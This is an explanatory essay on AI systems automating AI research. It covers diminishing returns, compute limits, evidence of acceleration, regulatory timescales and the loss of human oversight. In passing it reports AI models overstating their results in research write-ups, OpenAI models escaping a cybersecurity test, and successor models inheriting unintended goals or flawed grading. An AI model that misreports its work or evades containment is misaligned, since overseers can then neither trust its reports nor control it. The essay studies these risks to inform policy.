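A company sets its AI systems to look for better algorithms, code and training data. Their discoveries make AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of a model or train a more capable one. The company puts the extra or more capable models to work on the same problems, and they find the next improvements sooner. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, but people did most of the work. In AI research, the share of the work that people do could shrink towards zero.

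A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from this loop alone, with the number of chips fixed. Software gets most of the attention because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models in one benchmark used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

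Such a workforce might still make slow progress. Good ideas become harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take a fixed time however many researchers there are.

### Diminishing returns

Economists summarise the first of these frictions in a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

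Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort per month then grows in proportion to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But there are also twice as many researchers to supply it, which gives:

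time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the work required and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan, Winter and colleagues use as the current rate of improvement from software alone.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
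|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9 months | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.2 months | 1 week | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take seven times as long with r at 0.8 as with r at 1.9, so the dispute over acceleration is mostly about r. A burst of progress could still happen with r below 1. The table starts at today's pace, but a company that replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones would start much faster, even if it then slowed down.

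Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two extend well below 1, one of them to 0.4.

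Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in these numbers. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that modern language models depend on. They had only average growth rates for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. Their formula comes from studies of whole economies, in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs many times. When they used OpenAI's computing budget and staff numbers instead of papers, their figures implied an r just under 1.

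Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields and calculated that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. At that rate, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The calculation applies only after full automation, and only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears.

The averages imply an r of about 1.4, for which the formula above gives 82% and a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months. The paper's figure is faster because, in the fitted data, doubling the number of researchers at work more than doubles their output. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, and large teams usually have the opposite problem because people duplicate one another's work. Allowing for duplication would make the wait longer than 23 months, but still short compared with the time governments usually take to write rules,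 so the correction matters less than whether r is above 1.

### Computing power

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a company with a million AI researchers but no extra chips would have very little computing power for each. This shortage would stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI only if careful thinking cannot replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

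Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, a software-driven explosion can happen only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any automation.

One study estimated σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute between chips and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It used the companies' response as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. In a simple model σ was 2.58, so the loop of AI improving AI could continue. A second model focused on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. These experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. In this model σ was −0.10,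 which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

Nobody knows which model is right, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

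The two models differ on whether small experiments are informative about large AI models. Researchers already predict the performance of large training runs from much smaller ones, which supports the first model. However, some of the most important software advances help large AI models much more than small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Software progress might therefore slow at a company that stopped adding chips.

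Erdil and Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, think a shortage of compute would probably stop the feedback loop early. They accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, and they suspect that the first helped cause the second. They argue that if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were about 0.7, as it is between labour and capital in American manufacturing, a software-driven explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

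A standard formula shows how strict this limit is. If computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, which is roughly Ho and Whitfill's guess for AI companies, and σ is 0.7, even infinitely many researchers could raise research output only about 2.6 times on a fixed stock of chips. But this ceiling depends on companies already having about the right mix of researchers and chips. At a company with the same chips and one slow researcher, hiring more people would raise output by far more than 2.6 times. If AI companies are short of good researchers today, the ceiling is higher. The figure of 0.7 comes from factories, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI research.

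In a middle case, where σ is exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but they help less if computing power doesn't grow with them. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut their estimates of r by a factor of three, taking the highest from 1.9 to about 0.6. Even at that highest estimate, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last. So the optimistic estimates of r support an explosion only if researchers can replace computing power fairly easily.

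Erdil and Barnett's other evidence now looks weaker. They argued that programmers had already automated much of their work, first with software libraries and then with AI tools, without any dramatic acceleration. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that automation can have a large effect on progress, at least at one company. Erdil and Barnett also argued that fully automating research would require so many abilities that AI would automate most ordinary jobs first. Their main example is medical research, where they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks. But AI research may be easier to automate, because it takes place mostly on computers and often has clear measures of success.

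### Tasks that resist automation

If AI systems did 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go ten times as fast. Faster AI could not improve on that. If they did 95%, the limit would be twenty times.

These limits change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many kinds of task that cannot easily replace one another, with better technology steadily shrinking the share that only people can do. Any speed-up then depends on that share shrinking fast enough. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion for hardware and software together, but acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult.

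A part of the software that is hard to improve can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its efficiency. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements that are easy to test and progress then slows unless AI can also help with the harder ones.

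They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. Models learn fastest when a computer can check their answers immediately, as in programming and mathematics. If automated AI research depended on such checks, it might produce systems that excel at programming long before it produced systems that are good at biology, where experiments have to wait for living cells. This matters because the main justification for the risk category is that it gives warning of other dangers, and the same acceleration could bring cyberattacks much closer but biological weapons only slightly closer. The advance might not stay narrow, though, because an AI system that excelled at research might discover how to learn from much less data.

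### Processes that take a fixed time

A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers don't make it finish sooner. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds his analysis around this delay. He calls the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time".

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous and predict infinite progress by a particular date if r is above 1. In the table's last row, that date is about 16 months away. But AI improves in steps, and infinite progress in a finite time would require infinitely many of them. Ord proves that this can happen only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first step takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many steps fit into four years. Training runs and experiments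 almost certainly have some minimum length, so real progress would eventually stop following this pattern.

Ord's result rules out only an infinite explosion, though it is sometimes a reason to expect less from an explosion. Suppose, hypothetically, that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and that automation cuts the time between generations from six months to one month, where it stays. Capability would then grow about 4,000-fold a year instead of fourfold. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up in this way, continue at a high but steady rate for a while, and then level off as it approached some limit on what AI could achieve. A government trying to prepare might find 4,000-fold growth in a year as unmanageable as infinite growth.

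Companies can also work around long training runs by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient. Nobody has good evidence on how much either method could reduce the delay. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the delay was shrinking.

### Tests of how much research AI can do

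Most of the evidence from 2026 is about automation, meaning how much research AI systems can do or already do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking automation separately from the pace of AI progress.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

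Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose human authors had not yet published their answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes a surprising result harder to explain away. Two questions are a small sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly.

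Both studies are good evidence that AI could not replace a research team in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence against acceleration, because a system that fails to invent a technique alone may still save human researchers weeks of work. Companies have also since built better models than the ones tested.

AI did better on practical tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. This result also measures automation, mostly of work that does not make AI models better.

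Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal figures come closer to measuring real AI research. Both companies have published AI's share of their code and research work. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that its Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the amount of text OpenAI's researchers generated with AI more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

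The comparison of research decisions is the most informative of these because it tests judgement. The growth in computing and text shows that researchers find the models worth using, but it is weak evidence of how much faster those researchers make discoveries. And if the share of computing started near zero, it could still be small after a hundredfold increase.

### Evidence that progress has accelerated

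Surveys of staff come closer to measuring acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers reported about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate. An earlier study, published in 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

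Cunningham and colleagues use the Anthropic figure to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. If r is 1, each one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the loop will slow down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, so the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

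This is the best available attempt to quantify the whole loop, but its conclusion could easily change. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the 9% estimate. But the survey probably overstates the gain, and making researchers more productive raises total research output by less than the productivity gain because experiments also need chips. The 9% is also an average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so the most recent models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

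The index can also show acceleration directly, but only if its scores start rising more steeply from one model to the next. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points in October, just behind the leaders. A single score cannot show how fast models are improving. Even a steeper rise is hard to interpret, because the apparent rate of progress depends on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved at a steady rate on the usual rating scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

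METR's estimate for Anthropic measures acceleration more directly than any of the tests because it compares how fast the company's models improved in two periods. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests a faster change than most forecasters expected. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's central estimate is below a tripling and uses a different measure, but it came three years before 2029.

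In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was speeding up one company's research. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast assumes that the speedup will continue, which the estimate does not measure.

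A speed-up at one company doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. When a company gives its researchers much better tools, progress accelerates at first whether r is 0.8 or 1.9. Ord adds that rising growth rates don't show where the process will end. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but consistent with several very different futures. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating after a company had stopped adding chips and staff, and no frontier company has stopped adding either.

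## Whether oversight would fall behind

Even a speed-up that never became self-sustaining could be dangerous if the people who build defences and write laws kept working at their present pace. This worry is the basis of an argument for regulating research itself:

1. New dangers arrive when AI systems gain new capabilities.
2. Defences, tests and laws take a roughly fixed time to prepare.
3. Automated AI research shortens the time between one capability and the next.
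4. Rules that wait for each danger therefore act too late.
5. Automated AI research, as the accelerator, therefore needs a trigger of its own.

Automation shortens the time between capabilities by an uncertain amount, but METR's estimate of a near doubling at Anthropic is enough to make the argument worth testing. The argument's final step also needs a premise missing from the list, that a trigger on research would protect people better than responding faster to each danger.

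### Eighteen days' notice

Suppose a company tests its models for help with biological weapons and sets a warning threshold well below the dangerous level. If its models take six months at the present pace to get from the threshold to the dangerous level, the test gives six months' notice. The gap in capability between the two levels is fixed, so faster progress shortens the notice. At twice the present pace, the notice would be three months, and at ten times the pace, about 18 days. If progress kept accelerating during those 18 days, the notice would be shorter still.

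The company could also miss the alarm altogether. If it tests every three months, a test will fall within an 18-day window only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the model will already be past the dangerous level by the next test.

Governments have rarely done anything important in 18 days. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that a senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and that it became law on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), which adds that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The whole effort therefore took longer than SB 53's dates suggest. The last stage was much quicker. Amendments of 5 September wrote the present Act into the bill 24 days before the governor signed it, according to an analysis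 by the California Legislature.

In Europe, nearly 1,000 participants began work on the code of practice on 30 September 2024, and the European Commission expected it by May 2025. The final text arrived on 10 July (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The legal obligations behind it applied from August 2025, but the Commission gave the AI Office no power to enforce them until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

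Developing a vaccine takes longer than running the tests that would show a need for it. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. Even then, procedure slowed the process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a key Food and Drug Administration meeting came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

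The last column of the table shows how much progress AI would make during each interval if research ran ten times as fast, measured by how long that progress would take at today's pace.

| Interval | Length | Progress at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of an American vaccine meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| SB 53, from the September amendments to signature | 24 days | 8 months |
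| Between a company's risk summaries under SB 53 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Between Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports | 6 months | 5 years |
| EU code, from first meeting to final text | 9 months | 8 years |
| Covid vaccine, from genome to American authorisation | 11 months | 9 years |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 10 years |
| EU code, from first meeting to enforcement for new models | 22 months | 18 years |

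Of these processes, only the notice period for the meeting takes 18 days or less. However, a government can complete some of them before a warning comes. California doesn't need a new law each time a model crosses an existing threshold, and OpenAI could restrict its Astra model quickly because it had already written the rule. Slow lawmaking is therefore a problem mainly for dangers that no rule covers yet, but having rules ready doesn't solve the problem of slow manufacturing.

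### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars were describing the growing gap between technology and law, which they call the "pacing problem", long before modern AI. One cause is that legislators often write laws as if conditions won't change. In 1990 the US Congress based a series of escalating requirements for places with polluted air on the ozone standard of the day. When the Environmental Protection Agency changed the standard seven years later, the requirements stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. Courts are slow too. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's business practices in 2001, some of the conduct was six years old, which the court said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

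These examples show that governments are usually slow, but the claim that they need a fixed amount of time is too strong. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid. But legislatures often need a crisis before they act this quickly, and a law passed after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims. Acting early is also risky, because a law written before anyone understands a technology can lock in a bad definition, which a legislature can't revise as easily as Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research.

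David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this difficulty in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his summary. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, too many other things depended on the car.

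Croy thinks Collingridge's dilemma leaves out a middle period, when people can make partly reliable predictions and still have time to act on them. Many technologies are in this period, and AI probably is too. Faster research would shorten it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma more broadly by identifying its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is the weakest for AI, because companies already test for several dangers that have not yet happened, which nobody could have done for smog in 1908.

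Collingridge himself advised making decisions whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to undo, and keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on just one. His advice gives some support to intervening at the research stage, because a company can pause a research programme on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without predicting how severe the mistakes will be. The same objection applies to a trigger based on research speed. The trigger would delay research, including research that would have led to new medicines, and deciding whether the delay is worthwhile requires an estimate of the harm it would prevent. Collingridge's dilemma shows that waiting for certainty is a poor policy, but it doesn't provide a way to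 estimate that harm.

### Defences that can speed up and defences that can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology doesn't speed everything up equally, so human thought and institutions with rigid schedules would fall behind. They imagine the last century of change packed into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

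The thought experiment is limited as evidence about AI because the length of the real crisis depended largely on ships, letters and human deliberation, and better technology would not have made all of these ten times faster. But MacAskill and Moorhouse do show that time to think can change a decision. They also propose a version in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. This version is closer to the situation of a regulator who receives a new risk report before finishing the last one.

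Defenders are best placed in software, because they can use the same AI models as attackers. Fist and colleagues give two examples: Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government programme of 30-day early access to new models. Defenders can use such access to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The 30-day period is fixed, so it would not shrink if research sped up, whereas the notice given by a capability test would.

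A repair, however, protects only those who install it. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that digital threats and defences can keep pace with each other, though they acknowledge that organisational procedures could still slow defenders. An AI system might write a repair in minutes, but a hospital might then wait weeks for permission to restart the machines that need it, while attackers need no permission to act.

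In biology, the slow part of the defence is making and delivering vaccines. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that rapid progress on safeguards against misuse may not help if models that can help with biological weapons arrive before those safeguards are adequate. But a government can prepare some defences years ahead, before any warning. A vaccine has to match its pathogen, whereas air filters and protective masks work against many pathogens and can be installed or stockpiled early.

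Physical work slows attackers too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less dramatic progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Creating an entirely new pathogen would involve similar delays, but copying a known one would involve fewer, so faster AI progress is most likely to outpace defences against known pathogens.

Companies also need time to secure their own systems. In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices require more than two years of preparation, and that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years of sustained effort. They treat the arrival of highly capable research agents as a deadline for finishing this work. If a company started a two-year project only when its research was ten times as fast, AI would make 20 years of ordinary progress before the project was finished. This is a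 strong reason to start early, though a company can do that without a legal category for automated research.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Some researchers reject the idea that danger arrives as soon as AI can cause it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research.

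Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A company that discovered drugs ten times as fast would mostly have a longer queue of drugs waiting for trials. Kapoor and colleagues think many people stop the analysis there, when they should also ask whether the trials could be faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

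This puts Kapoor and colleagues at odds with two groups. The first expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this belief to many AI executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues agree with this group that institutions provide stability in a turbulent period and that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they also want serious reform of the institutions.

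They also favour a wide range of defences besides making AI systems behave as intended, and call resilience the most neglected. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't think society can rely on keeping them away from dangerous people. They are sceptical of the evidence behind many forecasts of explosive progress, since most tests of research automation use tasks with easily checked answers. They plan to give AI agents long, open-ended research tasks at regular intervals, partly to get early warning if the forecasts are right.

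In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that in fields where safety is critical, the adoption of AI lags decades behind its invention. If this continues, regulators will have years to watch most of its effects develop. AEI's *The coming acceleration* accepts that steam engines, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, but suggests that AI able to improve itself could cut this to years. Neither argument can settle how quickly people will adopt systems that don't exist yet.

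Some harms, however, do not require wide adoption. A single group with a single model could release a pathogen next year, even though hospitals might take 20 years to start using AI for diagnosis. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could also do harm without having any customers. In such cases slow adoption makes things worse, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to adopt defences that use it. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore much more reassuring about job losses than about biological weapons.

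Attackers need access to a model before they can misuse it, so how soon a danger arrives depends on how fast capabilities spread as well as how fast the leading developer advances. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leading company automated its research, the gap would widen, and criminals who relied on open models might get a dangerous one no earlier than before. If every developer sped up tenfold, the same gap in capability would last only about 12 days. A thief who copied the leading model would remove the gap.

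### A separate trigger or faster institutions

Even if waiting for each danger before regulating it is too slow, governments could speed up their response without creating a separate category for automated research. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest using AI in policy work and preparing emergency plans that officials can activate as evidence comes in. American agencies can already use direct final rulemaking, issuing a rule without the usual round of public comment and withdrawing it if substantial opposition follows. Lawmakers can also let an expert body adjust thresholds, or give a law an expiry date so that they have to reconsider it.

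Testing could speed up too. A company could test its models after a set amount of progress instead of a set number of months. If it tested after every month's worth of progress at the ordinary pace, the six-month margin in the earlier example would include about six tests no matter how fast progress became. At ten times that pace, however, the tests would be three days apart, and staff might struggle to interpret one set of results before the next arrived.

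Setting the warning threshold earlier also has limits. If research sped up tenfold, six months' notice would require a threshold set five years of progress, at today's pace, before the dangerous level. If research instead continued at today's pace, the safeguards would take effect years too soon and cover models that posed little danger. A regulator who knew the pace of research could adjust the margin accordingly. The timescale argument therefore strongly supports requiring companies to report how fast their research is going, even if lawmakers use the information only to set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

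A threshold for research speed would add a commitment to act when the pace reached a particular level. In the model of full automation that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, the pace would rise from double today's to ten times today's in about seven and a half months, or about ten months if doubling the number of researchers only doubled their output. The EU took nine months just to draft its code, so a trigger at double today's pace would leave time to activate existing plans but probably not to write new rules. Anthropic may have taken four months to announce that it had met its own threshold, and a similar delay would use up about half of the seven and a half months.

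The value of such a trigger depends on what it sets off. If it only leads to more frequent tests and more spending on vaccines, a reporting duty backed by a prepared plan could do the same job. This argument for a separate category is strongest where defences depend on physical work that nobody can finish in advance and attackers could quickly obtain a dangerous model. Vaccines against particular pathogens fit this description better than software repairs. In such cases, faster lawmaking would not produce the vaccine any sooner, and limiting the pace of research might be the only way to gain the time to make it.

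## Harms that do not depend on speed

Limiting the pace of research helps with dangers that arise because people have too little time. Suppose that AI systems took over nearly all AI research but progress stayed at today's pace. This could happen if good ideas became harder to find and the extra labour only offset this. Vaccine makers and legislators would have as much time as they have now, so any added danger would come from automation itself rather than from speed. This scenario is therefore the strongest test of the claim that automated AI research is a hazard in its own right.

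In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Like Clymer and colleagues, they separate the risks of automation from those of speed. Automation could make people less able to understand and control AI research. Toner and colleagues expect faster research to leave less time for review, so part of that loss would disappear if research stayed at today's pace. But they also expect two problems that do not require faster progress. Automated research would produce fewer results that people can follow, and competition would push companies to automate even if they dislike the effects.

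### Loss of human understanding

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more work to check, while people who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it.

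Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much of the output of automated AI research people could read. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would generate around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers reading 250 words a minute could read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. If a token counts as a word, they could read one ten-thousandth of the output. Lermen projects that growth in computing power alone would reduce that share to about a millionth within four years.

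The estimate assumes that the agents, taken together, write almost constantly, but even if they wrote a hundred times less, people could read only 1% of it. A better objection is that no research director reads everything a thousand human employees write, but the director can usually assume that the person who did each piece of work understands it. When agents do the work, there may be nobody who does. The problem also doesn't require fast progress, because a company that needed ten times as much research to maintain today's pace would have roughly ten times as much to check.

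Companies would have to trust AI systems to summarise the work and flag anything suspicious. Lermen adds that people who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes researchers who kept their authority while each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person could inspect closely. It warns that human involvement could become a placebo.

There is some evidence that skills fade too. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI made developers who were learning a new programming library worse at understanding it and at reading and debugging code, without making them much faster on average. Because the developers were learners, the results are weaker evidence about experts. The evidence from inside AI companies is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as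 writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Bodkin and colleagues also studied code reviews in more than 2,000 public repositories run by AI developers and by larger organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Meanwhile, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with signs of AI use and by 54% on other changes. Reviewers therefore seem to write roughly as many comments as before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since AI-written code might be wordier or contain fewer mistakes. Companies may also review their private code differently.

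Some of the evidence that AI works well is now produced by AI. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, but another instance of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Claude also judged the comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff. A judge with the same blind spots as the model it assesses could overrate that model. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

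The main objection is that automation could also improve oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time checking the agents' work. Anthropic found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its Claude website. Programmers also rely on compilers they have never read, although a compiler follows fixed rules and an agent may do the same task differently each time.

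Better tools have not made supervision reliable. Fist and colleagues note that after OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar but less serious incidents. The OpenAI models were not doing AI research, so the incident shows only that supervision of internal agents already fails sometimes.

Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits to detect a loss of understanding. They argue that approval is meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work, and that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it became too difficult for experts. The audit resembles a thesis defence, held at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. Auditors ask what the team understood when it accepted the work, and for each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer their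 questions. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field does not yet know.

The auditors could examine a random sample of projects. If a company's staff fail to understand a quarter of its projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If they fail to understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A team could fail at any pace of research, so the method suits a rule aimed at delegating research to AI. Critics could object that AI may come to review research better than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should have to provide strong evidence of this before they stop requiring human understanding. No company has tried the audits yet, and even a team that passed could produce a model with a flaw that nobody knew how to look for.

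### Flawed systems and their successors

A company that automates its research lets its present models shape its future ones. Toner and colleagues write that companies already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade answers. An employee at the workshop said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models. If the model doing this work has a flaw, its successor may inherit it. The flaw could be a goal the developers never intended, or an ordinary mistake, such as giving high marks to programs that only look finished. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may be undetectable, and that removing them is expensive because the company has to retrain the model.

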